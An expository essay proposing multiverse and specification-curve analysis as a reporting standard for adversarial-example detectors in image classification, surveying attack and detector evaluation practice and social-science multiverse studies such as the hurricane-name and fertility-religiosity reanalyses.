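# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis as a reporting standard for defences against adversarial examples

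## Adversarial examples, detectors and the single-configuration report

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature on defences at more than 3,000 papers and said it is often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only make the usual attacks overstate it. This may be partly because researchers typically run a defence with one group of settings, on one kind of machine, and report the result in a table.

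Changes too small to stop a person recognising an image can make a classifier mislabel it. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-110, a neural network that sorts the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as frog and truck. It labelled 92.49% of the unaltered test images correctly. When they changed the images, moving no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to zero.

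The attack they used, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from the original picture plus a little random noise. At each step the attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, nudges the pixels that way, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. A cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step. Under the same limit, it left the same network with 25.75% accuracy. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under a better one, and Croce and colleagues warn that a poor step size or too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is.

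In symbols, let $f(x)_c$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $c$ for an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. A change $\delta$ to the image succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ is the most that the attacker may change each one. In the example above, $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 because researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

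### Detectors and their two error rates

A defender can try to harden the model so that it gives the right answer even on an altered input. The best-known way is adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. The defender can instead leave the model alone and build a detector, a second predictor that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, call the first approach proactive and the second reactive, and consider the first usually harder to carry out. Yun and colleagues make a practical case for detection, arguing that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and may lower accuracy on ordinary images, whereas an operator can add a detector to an existing model and adjust its sensitivity.

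A detector can miss adversarial examples or flag harmless inputs, so evaluating it requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

Suppose a test set holds 100 altered photographs and 100 harmless ones. Detector A flags all 200, so its detection rate and false positive rate are both 100%, which makes it useless. Detector B flags 90 of the altered photographs and 5 of the harmless ones, for rates of 90% and 5%. B is clearly better, but a test without the harmless photographs would rank A higher because it would measure only the detection rate.

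Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, point out that the test set for AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a detector for face recognition published in 2018, contained only adversarial examples. Such a test set cannot be used to measure the false positive rate. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, lists reporting both the true and false positive rates among the recommendations that Carlini and Wagner had already made in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

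Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an input counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. With Yun and colleagues' detector, a threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate catches 84.84% of FGSM examples. Lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reaches 25% catches 99.21%, but the share of harmless images that the system both accepts and labels correctly drops from 88.71% to 71.60%.

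To avoid committing to a threshold, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random harmless input. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. But a deployed detector has to use a particular threshold, and where attacks are rare, only very low false positive rates are useful. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 inputs, 1% of them adversarial, where a 5% false positive rate produces about 50 false alarms and there are only ten adversarial inputs to find. For this reason *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents another recent detector, reports the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate alongside the AUC.

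### What the attacker knows

Neither rate means much without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The threat model includes the perturbation bound, which Croce and colleagues keep small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Other threat models allow a large change to a small region, such as the specially designed glasses that Liu and colleagues say a criminal might wear to defeat face recognition.

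For a detector, the most important part of the threat model is whether the attacker takes the detector into account. In an oblivious attack, the attacker tries to fool the classifier and ignores the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to counter the particular defence, for instance by searching for an image that fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's score low.

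### Why an explanation might give an attack away

A model explanation describes, in terms a person can understand, how a model arrives at a prediction. Liu and colleagues distinguish explanations of features, which identify the parts of an input that mattered most, from explanations of the model's internals, which describe what its components respond to. The simplest kind uses the gradient $\nabla_x f_c(x)$, which measures how much the score for class $c$ would change if each pixel changed slightly. The prediction currently depends on the pixels with large gradient values.

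An attacker can alter a photograph of one person so that a network recognises another. The eyes, nose and mouth look the same as before, so the wrong name probably comes from something a human would not use to recognise a face. An explanation of the prediction might reveal this. Explanation-based detectors, such as AmI, therefore examine which features or neurons a prediction rests on and flag the input if they are the wrong ones.

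The idea is reasonable, but attackers can use explanation tools as well as defenders can. Liu and colleagues show that the gradient used to explain a prediction also gives the most effective direction for changing it, and FGSM relies on nearly the same calculation.

### The usual results table

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) contains a compact example of how researchers report a detector. The test uses one network (ResNet-18), one dataset (CIFAR-10) and four attacks:

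| Attack | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Many small steps along the gradient | 0.982 |
| FGSM | One step along the gradient | 0.880 |
| AutoAttack | Four attacks run in sequence | 0.972 |
| Square | Random square-shaped changes, without gradients | 0.888 |

The detector's settings came unchanged from experiments on a different problem, finding hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model. That counts in the result's favour, since it suggests that nobody tuned the detector to these four attacks. It is still a single configuration, meaning one group of hyperparameter values (the settings that a person fixes before running the method). A table like this has one row per attack, and everything else stands still. Among the choices that a reader cannot see in it are:

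- The detector's other possible settings. Yun and colleagues use small auxiliary networks that try to reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last one. When they cut the depth of these networks from five layers to two, the AUC of that component rose by 10.96 percentage points against Square and fell by 2.03 against PGD.
- The threshold, wherever the authors report only an AUC.
- The attack's own settings, such as the perturbation bound, the step size and the number of steps. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Yun and colleagues the bound is 0.05 for FGSM, 0.02 for PGD and 8/255 (about 0.03) for the remaining attacks, because they followed the earlier papers with which they compared their detector.
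- Which altered images count. Zhou and colleagues test only on those that succeeded in fooling the classifier; someone else might keep the failures.
- The classifier, the dataset and the sample of images.
- The random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run.
- The platform: the operating system, the deep-learning framework (the software library in which people build and run neural networks), the library versions and the hardware.

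Such choices can matter even within one paper. In their main table, Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 99.99% against AutoAttack. For the same attack, classifier and dataset, an appendix reports detection rates of 88.86% at a false positive rate of 5% and 93.87% at 50%. The detection rate never falls as the false positive rate rises, so the appendix figures cap the AUC at about 96%, and the two results cannot describe the same run. Going by the paper's list of attack settings, the perturbation bound appears to be 8/255 in both cases. Something else must have differed, but the tables don't show what. The main table also gives a standard deviation over five runs, which rounds to zero, but this measures only the variation between runs and not the effect of the choices behind them.

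Authors disclose a good deal outside their tables. Zhou and colleagues, whose detector tests batches of inputs instead of single ones, give their software versions (Python 3.9.18, PyTorch 2.7 and CUDA 12.4) and describe two machines, a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card and a cluster with A100 cards. They include the machines' memory and disk space but not the operating system. They also list the fixed settings and average every result over ten trials with different random seeds. They report thirteen further groups of experiments, but none of these compares detection on the two machines.

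One of the thirteen papers, by Zhou and colleagues, does vary the detector's settings. Across five values of a kernel bandwidth, which controls how close two inputs must be to count as similar, the detection rate stayed between 76.2% and 77.0%. They also varied the number of noisy copies that one component of the detector makes of each image. That component flagged about half of the adversarial batches with 200 or 100 copies, but 34.8% with 50. However, they changed one setting at a time, and the two tests use different perturbation bounds and batch sizes. The paper covers roughly half of the fifteen possible combinations of bandwidth and number of copies. If a low number of copies reduced detection only at certain bandwidths, these tests could miss it.

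In multiverse analysis, social scientists run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results. Ma and Ye found that the performance of AmI, a defence against adversarial examples, varied with a hyperparameter, the operating system and the deep-learning framework. Would requiring multiverse analysis for such defences have exposed this weakness? And how much of the practice would still work when attackers respond to the defence, given that the data in a social-science study usually do not respond to the analyst?

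## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

Most statistical studies involve choices like those that a detector's results table leaves out. A psychologist testing whether one thing affects another must decide which participants to exclude, how to turn answers into a score, which other variables to hold constant and which statistical model to fit. Often several options are defensible at each step, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. A specification, which some authors call a universe, is one complete set of these choices.

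The number of specifications grows quickly because researchers can usually combine any option at one step with any option at the next. In *The multiverse of universes*, Götz, Sarma and O'Boyle (2024) give the example of three decisions with four options each, which make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 specifications. A fourth decision with four options brings the total to 256. Most papers report only one or a handful of the possible specifications.

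The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. A single analysis of pure noise therefore has about a 5% chance of producing a significant result. Someone who tried 20 independent analyses of noise would have a 64% chance of getting at least one, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Specifications that use the same data are closely related, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%, and a reader who sees only the published analysis can't calculate it.

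Some authors may search for the specification that gives a publishable result, but the problem can also arise without bad intentions. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), uses Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's phrase "invisible multiplicity" for the analyses that researchers could have run but didn't. Researchers rarely correct their p-values for these analyses.

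### One finding, 120 data sets

In 2013 Durante, Rae and Griskevicius published a study of whether women's fertility during the menstrual cycle affects how religious they say they are. They asked 275 women three questions about religion and averaged the answers. They sorted the women by fertility (high or low, based on the day of the cycle) and by relationship status (single or committed). Single women reported less religiosity when their fertility was high, while women in relationships reported more. The p-value for this interaction was .012.

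Four researchers used this study in 2016 to introduce multiverse analysis. They kept the raw answers and the statistical test, and varied only the steps in between, which turn raw answers into a data set ready for testing. Where possible they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original authors would probably have accepted them as reasonable. There were five choices:

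| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate when the next period will start | 2 |
| Which women count as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure of cycle length | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

The first choice, which days of the cycle count as high fertility, looks ordinary but can change which women are in the test and how they are grouped. The 2013 paper counted days 7 to 14 as high fertility and days 17 to 25 as low. It left out women on other days, so 163 of the 275 remained in the test. A later paper from the same laboratory counted days 9 to 17 as high and all other days as low, which would move a woman on day 8 from the high-fertility group to the low-fertility group.

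The options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but some are inconsistent. The study measured cycle length in two ways, as the length a woman reported and as the length computed from the dates of her last two periods. It makes little sense to use one measure to decide who has an irregular cycle and the other to predict her next period. This mismatch can occur in two ways, each in 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, so the researchers removed 60 and kept 120.

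They then ran the same test on all 120 data sets. The result was significant in 7 of them, or about 6%, and the other p-values were scattered between .05 and 1. If there were no effect, about 6 results would be significant on average. The published p-value of .012 therefore depended heavily on choices that the authors could easily have made differently. This doesn't prove that fertility has no effect on religiosity, because a large p-value may only mean that the data are too noisy to show one.

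Durante and colleagues had also found the effect on religiosity in a second study, of 502 women (p = .004). The multiverse for this study was larger because the women had also predicted the date of their next period, which added a third option to the second choice. Of the 210 data sets, 88 (42%) gave a significant result. That percentage is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers laid out all the p-values in a grid, with the options along the edges.

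Much of the disagreement came from one answer on the questionnaire. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which might mean single or committed. The original analysis counted women who chose this answer as single. When the researchers counted them as committed, most of the significant results for religiosity disappeared. The same switch changed nearly every result for the women's views on social issues from significant to nonsignificant. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose between these classifications, and cut the two multiverses from 120 and 210 data sets to 40 and 70.

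Short and colleagues warn against reading 7 out of 120 as a 6% probability that the effect is real. How often a result appears in a multiverse depends on how many options the researchers happened to list. If they had thought of five more ways to define high fertility, the percentage would probably have been different for the same women.

### Listing the specifications

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed specification-curve analysis at about the same time. Researchers often treat it as a form of multiverse analysis. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry from the open-research training network FORRT, mentions that it differs in the kind of plot it uses and in its use of statistical tests to interpret the results as a group.

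*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a three-step method in which researchers list the reasonable specifications, run and plot them all, and then test them jointly. A reasonable specification must be consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant. Two options are redundant if they are so similar that running both adds nothing. For example, a researcher who has used the logarithm of *x* + 1 (a common way to reduce the influence of very large values) has no reason to repeat the analysis with the logarithm of *x* + 1.1.

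Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, give a formal version. Let $y$ be the data and let

$$\Sigma^* = \{\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K\}$$

be the specifications that the researchers consider admissible. Each specification $\sigma$ turns the data into an estimate $T_\sigma(y)$. A conventional paper reports this estimate for one or a few values of $\sigma$, and a multiverse analysis reports it for all $K$. The set need not include every possible combination, since some may be invalid. All the estimates must, however, concern the same quantity or comparable ones. Otherwise they may differ only because the analyses answer different questions. Researchers can disagree about which specifications belong in $\Sigma^*$, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

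Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a finding that had already caused an argument. In 2014 Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions behind this result:

- Which storms to include. Jung and colleagues left out the two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416). One could keep either or both, or also drop up to three storms that caused extreme damage.
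- How to measure femininity: a rating from 1 to 11, or simply male or female.
- Which regression model to use: one designed for counts, or an ordinary linear model of the logarithm of deaths.
- What exactly the hypothesis predicts. Jung and colleagues tested whether names matter more in storms that do more damage. One could also test whether they matter on average, or bring in wind speed or another measure of a storm's strength.
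- What to control for, such as the year.

The combinations came to 1,728 specifications. The supplement to the 2020 version, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Specification curve analysis*, gives the same total, but the options listed there multiply to 864, half that, so the list probably leaves out a choice with two options. The supplement also explains some omissions. Adding tropical storms, which also have names, would have been sensible and would have more than doubled the sample, but the authors decided against it because few studies can expand their data so easily.

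### Reading the curve

A specification curve has two panels. The upper one shows the estimate from every specification, in order from smallest to largest. Below each estimate, the lower panel has a column of marks showing which choices produced it. The following miniature version uses invented numbers for a study of storm deaths with three yes-or-no choices, and so eight specifications:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
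|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate (extra deaths)** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Drop outliers | ● | | ● | | | ● | | ● |
| Control for year | | ● | ● | | ● | | | ● |
| Include tropical storms | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |

The marks for outliers and for the year are spread across the whole row, so these choices hardly affect the estimate. The marks for including tropical storms are all on the left, because including these storms cuts the estimate from well over one extra death to almost none. Researchers should therefore focus their debate on whether to include them.

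*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reads a real curve in the same way. It reran a published software-engineering study as a multiverse analysis and counted how many of the study's hypotheses came out as they had originally. The marks for one technical setting of the statistical model looked much the same at every value, but the choice of how to model time strongly affected the outcome.

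In the 2015 draft of the hurricane analysis, the estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more when a storm had a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the sign Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. The lower panel showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices, including a linear model and no control for the year. A researcher could have found a specification to support the claim that masculine names were deadlier, but the curve would have shown readers how atypical it was.

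The journal had published four letters disputing the hurricane paper, each objecting to particular parts of the analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that it could have published nearly 1,700 such letters, as well as 37 in the paper's defence. Their curve showed that even in specifications that kept the original set of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect nonsignificant. Readers could therefore see that the finding was fragile without deciding whether the critics were right about the statistics.

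There are too many specifications to plot them all clearly, so the draft shows only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. As an alternative, the 2020 supplement replaces the marks with a moving percentage. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates had no control for the year, compared with about a fifth of those near the middle. The moving percentage makes this pattern easier to see, but it no longer shows individual specifications.

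### Shuffling the names

Plotting the results doesn't show whether 37 significant specifications out of 1,728 is a lot or a little. Chance alone would produce about 86 on average if every test had the correct error rate. But the specifications all use nearly the same storms, so their results are correlated and the usual formulas for independent tests don't apply. A single coincidence in the data could make hundreds of them significant at once, and without it there might be none.

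Simonsohn and colleagues use a permutation test instead, which finds out what chance can do by imitating it:

1. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes and leave everything else in place, including deaths, damage and dates. Any remaining link between names and deaths is now a coincidence.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and count the significant results that share the more common sign.
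3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Find the proportion of shuffled data sets that do at least as well as the real one.

If $S(y)$ is the count for the real data and $S(y^{(b)})$ is the count for the $b$-th shuffled data set, the p-value for the whole curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{b=1}^{500} \mathbf{1}\left[S(y^{(b)}) \ge S(y)\right] = \frac{425}{500} = .85.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, where names could not have mattered, at least 37 specifications were significant. The real data therefore supported the hypothesis no more than shuffled data usually did.

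This test tolerates some faulty specifications. If one of the regression models produces false positives too often, it will also do so on the shuffled data, so the comparison remains fair. The 2020 supplement demonstrates this with simulated data, using a related method that resamples the data instead of shuffling them. The simulation used five regressions of a kind that didn't suit the data, with no real effect to find. Each regression gave a significant result more than 40% of the time, but the joint tests did so only about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

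The permutation test assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is only roughly true. The hurricanes before 1979 all had names of one sex, as noted in the supplement. Shuffling across the whole period gives some of these storms names they could never have had, and mixes the effect of names with anything else that changed over the years. I expect this to matter little here because the result is so weak, but it could matter in a closer case.

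When the variable of interest was not random, shuffling it makes no sense, so researchers use a bootstrap instead. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* describes the procedure. For each specification, the researchers subtract the estimated effect from the outcome, so that the data contain no effect. They then draw rows at random, with replacement, run every specification on the same rows, and repeat this 500 times. Shuffling and the bootstrap both show what chance alone would produce, so neither carries over to security claims, where an attacker picks the inputs.

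The method can also confirm a finding. In an experiment reported in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They gave some applicants distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal, and gave others names such as Emily or Greg. Applicants with Black names received fewer calls from employers and seemed to benefit less from a better résumé.

Simonsohn and colleagues tested both findings with the same 90 specifications: two regression models, three samples (men, women or everyone) and 15 ways to measure the quality of a résumé. For the main finding, all 90 estimates pointed the same way and 85 were significant. None of the 500 shuffled data sets had as many, so p < .002. The evidence is strong, but the test was less demanding than 90 specifications may suggest, because most of the variety comes from the measures of résumé quality, which have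 more to do with the second finding, as they acknowledge.

The evidence for that second finding was weaker, with 13 of the 90 specifications significant. Chance would produce only 4.5 on average, but because the specifications' results are correlated, about 16% of the shuffled data sets had 13 or more significant specifications.

### What the summary numbers leave out

To compare one curve with 500 others, researchers have to reduce each to a single number. R-universe's software documentation, *Inference with specification curve analysis*, lists the three statistics in current use.

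The median estimate shows the typical size of the effect but not how widely the estimates vary. In the miniature curve above, the median is 1.0 extra deaths, although no specification produces an estimate close to that. *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* notes that real multiverses have also had several peaks, in which case neither the median nor the mean may describe them well.

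The share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction does not reflect the size of the effect. It also counts p-values of .049 and .0001 as the same, and .049 and .051 as different.

Stouffer's Z avoids that cutoff. It converts each p-value into a z-value, which measures how far a result lies from zero in units of its own uncertainty, and combines them:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

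A tiny effect can have a large z-value if the sample is big enough, so this statistic doesn't measure practical importance. A few very strong specifications can also offset many weak ones.

The 2015 draft used the share of estimates with the same sign instead of Stouffer's Z. That share ignores the size and significance of the estimates, and it can be uninformative. In the résumé study, all 90 estimates had the predicted sign, yet the p-value was .125. Because ties count as half, about a quarter of the shuffled data sets must also have had all 90 estimates on one side.

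None of these numbers show which choices produced which results, so they can't replace the lower panel of the plot. Readers also can't use a significant joint test to decide which specifications to believe. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) describes a newer approach, PIMA, that addresses this. It tests whether the effect is present in at least one specification, and then tests individual specifications with a correction for how many there are.

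### How the method differs from its neighbours

Economists have long printed robustness tables, in which each column gives the result of a different specification. The authors choose which columns to include. Götz and colleagues call the practice unsystematic and point out that authors can show only the alternatives that agree with their preferred result. In a multiverse analysis, authors instead choose the options for each decision, and those options determine the combinations.

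An ablation study, which is common in machine learning, removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. The reduced versions are built only for comparison. In a multiverse, by contrast, every specification should be one that the researchers could have reported as their main analysis. Short and colleagues suggest asking whether each specification would survive peer review if it were the only analysis in the paper.

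A hyperparameter search may run as many configurations as a multiverse analysis, but its purpose is to find the best one and discard the rest. Choosing the best configuration makes sense when there are correct answers to check against, such as the labels on photographs used to test a classifier. A psychologist doesn't know the true size of an effect, so Short and colleagues warn against ranking analyses by the size of the effect they find. A large effect may come from a biased measurement.

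Researchers who preregister commit to an analysis before they see the data. This stops them from choosing a specification because of its result, but if they register only one, nobody learns whether another would have given a different answer. Had Durante and colleagues preregistered their first analysis, its p-value would still have been .012, and 113 of the 120 data sets would still have given nonsignificant results. Researchers can combine preregistration with multiverse analysis by preregistering the whole set of specifications, which also makes it harder to drop the inconvenient ones later.

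In a many-analyst study, several teams analyse the same data to answer the same question, each in its own way. The variation comes from the choices that different experts actually make, whereas in a multiverse analysis one team lists the choices that someone might reasonably make. Independent teams may think of options that a single team would miss. But Götz and colleagues note that many-analyst studies take a lot of time and labour, and with one preferred analysis per team they cover few of the possible combinations of choices.

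The most similar method is extreme bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer proposed in 1983. The researcher runs a regression with each possible combination of control variables and calls a relationship robust only if it is significant in every regression. Xavier Sala-i-Martin later relaxed this requirement so that only a weighted average of the test results had to be significant. Both versions vary only the control variables, while a multiverse analysis can vary any decision.

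In a worked example, Götz and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether a sense of purpose affects health, based on a survey of Japanese adults. Including or excluding each of six control variables gives 2⁶ = 64 specifications, and an extreme bounds analysis would stop there. They also varied the treatment of outliers, the scaling of the variables and the type of regression, with two options each, which raised the total to 512.

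Leamer's criterion is also much stricter than a joint test. The main finding of the résumé study would fail it, because five of the 90 specifications were not significant.

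## Which choices belong in the set

The median estimate, the share of significant results and the joint test all depend on which specifications the researchers choose to run, so two teams can run specification curves on the same data and disagree. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed three data sets on adolescents' well-being and use of digital technology, and concluded that any association between the two was small. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their decisions, ran another specification curve on the same data sets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, give this as an example of a multiverse that failed to persuade. Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria for a reasonable specification don't settle such a dispute, because both teams can claim to have met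 them.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options

In 2021 Del Giudice and Gangestad proposed sorting options into three types before running any analyses. Options are equivalent (Type E) if researchers can expect them to answer the question equally well. They are non-equivalent (Type N) if they measure different things, estimate different effects or differ in precision. Researchers should then leave out the less justifiable ones. If researchers cannot tell whether options are equivalent, the options are uncertain (Type U).

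The hurricane study includes a pair of equivalent options. A researcher can control for a storm's minimum air pressure, which reflects its strength, or leave it out. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) considers four causal accounts of the hurricane data, and either choice is acceptable in all four. A storm's strength does not affect which name it gets, so both analyses estimate the same effect of the name on deaths.

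For non-equivalent options, Short and colleagues use two common ways to score a psychological test. One is the proportion of correct answers. The other, d′, separates the ability to tell things apart from a general tendency to answer "yes":

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose Anna and Ben must say which words on a list they have seen before, and half of the words are old. Anna recognises 90% of the old words but says "yes" to 50% of the new ones. Ben recognises 70% of the old words and says "yes" to 30% of the new ones. Both are right 70% of the time, but Anna's d′ is 1.28 and Ben's is 1.05. A study of overall accuracy and a study of memory could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about them.

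Economists who study whether union jobs pay more can't tell from the data whether they should control for occupation. If people's occupations influence both their pay and whether they get a union job, occupation is a confounder, and leaving it out biases the estimate. But if having a union job influences which occupation people move into, occupation is a mediator, and controlling for it removes the part of the effect that runs through occupation.

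Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend a separate multiverse for each account when the choice is uncertain. Rohrer and colleagues expect such uncertainty to be common, since social scientists are often unsure what causes what. They also warn that without preregistration, researchers could decide which options are equivalent based on whether they support their result.

Mixing the types can make a finding look more robust than it is. Okubo simulated data with a true effect of 0.5 and five possible control variables, which gives 2⁵ = 32 specifications. Across 300 simulated data sets, all the estimates had the same sign and 98.7% were significant. Okubo then grouped the specifications by four causal accounts that an analyst might hold, and the average estimates for the groups were 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09. Someone looking at all the specifications together would have seen that the effect was positive,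 but not how heavily its size depended on an unresolved causal question.

Mixing specifications that answer different questions can also make a finding look too fragile, because the estimates vary with the question. In a simulated example by Del Giudice and Gangestad, about 99% of the specifications in a mechanically generated multiverse were not equivalent.

Short and colleagues build on this work by distinguishing defensible specifications from equivalent ones. Researchers judge whether a specification is defensible by looking at it alone, and whether it is equivalent to the others by comparing them on a stated criterion. Both ways of scoring the memory test are defensible, since both appear in published research, but they are not equivalent as measures of memory. As in the fertility study, options that are defensible separately may not be defensible together.

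Which set to use depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a literature fails to replicate may want every defensible specification, because those are the ones researchers use, while someone testing whether a single effect is robust may need only the equivalent ones. Some researchers reject the idea of equivalent specifications, arguing that any difference in processing changes the data, so no two are strictly equivalent. Others would treat equivalence as a matter of degree.

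### The dispute over billions of regressions

This disagreement reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) with Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025). *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* examined four topics: the generosity of welfare states, democratisation, regional public services and trust in institutions. For the welfare state, Ganslmeier and Vlandas used every possible combination of 18 variables that earlier research had linked to generosity. They crossed these 262,143 combinations with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways to allow for lasting differences between countries or years, and three ways to calculate standard errors, which made 396,360,216 regressions. Each regression gives an estimate for every variable in it, so the four topics together produced over 3.6 billion estimates.

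Most of the 18 variables were significant in only 20% to 40% of their estimates, even with a lenient threshold of p < .1. Almost all had many significant estimates that were positive and many that were negative. The results for democratisation and public services were similarly unstable, but several predictors of trust in institutions were robust. The choice of sample and outcome measure mattered more than the choice of control variables.

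Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist, replied in a letter that many of these models were unjustified and had inflated the apparent uncertainty. Okubo lists her rules: researchers should leave out inferior estimation methods, non-equivalent samples and measures, and models that omit confounders or include variables affected by the supposed cause. When she applied them to a version of one of the four topics, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed. Her best argument is that if two models answer different questions, a difference between their results doesn't make either answer uncertain.

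Ganslmeier and Vlandas had tried to remove bad models. For instance, they repeated the welfare analysis with only the best-fitting 10% of models and got similar results. Auspurg also considers selection by fit misleading, according to *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), an announcement from her research group, Quantitative Social Research. Okubo's simulations support her view. Two automatic selection procedures kept a mediator in every simulated data set because it predicted the outcome so well, and they underestimated the true effect of 0.5 by 0.42 on average.

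In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) argued that researchers disagree about what is justified. For example, they may disagree about whether to test a theory of the welfare state on all the wealthy democracies in the OECD, on the European Union or only on Western Europe, and about which of three well-known indices of democracy is best. Ganslmeier and Vlandas wrote that narrowing the set risks "assuming away what sensitivity analyses are meant to explore".

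They also pointed out that over 65% of the coefficients in Auspurg's restricted set were not significant, so even her preferred models did not show a robust link between union membership and social spending. This is probably their most effective point, because it doesn't depend on whose list is right. But the estimates may be nonsignificant only because the data are noisy, so the figure doesn't show that the justified models contradict one another.

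### Sorting specifications by causal account

Okubo proposes a way to make part of this dispute explicit. Researchers draw each rival account as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. A mathematical rule determines which sets of control variables would give the right answer if that graph were correct. The researchers run every specification once but report the results separately for each account.

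They can then split the variation in two. Let $\mu_g$ and $v_g$ be the mean and variance of the estimates that account $g$ allows, $w_g$ the weight given to that account, and $\bar\mu$ the weighted average of the means. The total variance is

$$\underbrace{\sum_g w_g v_g}_{\text{within accounts}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between accounts}}.$$

Suppose one account allows estimates of −1 and 1, and another allows 0 and 2. With equal weights, the variance within accounts is 1 and the variance between them is 0.25, so disagreement about causes makes up 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the total. This share can mislead when the estimates within each account are close together. In a simulation where the accounts did not really differ, the median share was still 49%, because their averages differed by chance. Okubo therefore recommends also looking at the size of the gap between accounts.

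Okubo applied the method to three questions. The first two came from a 2018 paper in which Muñoz and Young ran nine billion regressions, though Okubo built somewhat different sets of specifications. For the third question, Okubo built a new multiverse.

| Question | All specifications | Specifications that fit an account |
|---|---|---|
| Do hurricanes with feminine names kill more people? | 16, of which 12.5% are significant | 0% to 25% significant, depending on the account |
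| Does job training raise earnings? | 1,296, of which 73% are positive, with an average of −$124 | 24, all positive, with an average of $967 |
| Do union jobs pay more? (1982 sample) | 768, of which 78% are positive and 75% are significant | 16, all positive and significant |

The hurricane finding stayed fragile, and bad controls don't explain why. One disputed control was property damage. If people prepare less for storms with feminine names, the name causes some of the damage, and controlling for damage would hide part of the effect. But the effect was weak whichever account of the damage Okubo used.

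For job training, the instability came from specifications that left out people's earnings before the programme. If people enter training because their earnings are low, leaving out those earlier earnings makes training look harmful. Across 256 basic combinations of controls, estimates ranged from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. Okubo found no account in the literature that would justify the omission.

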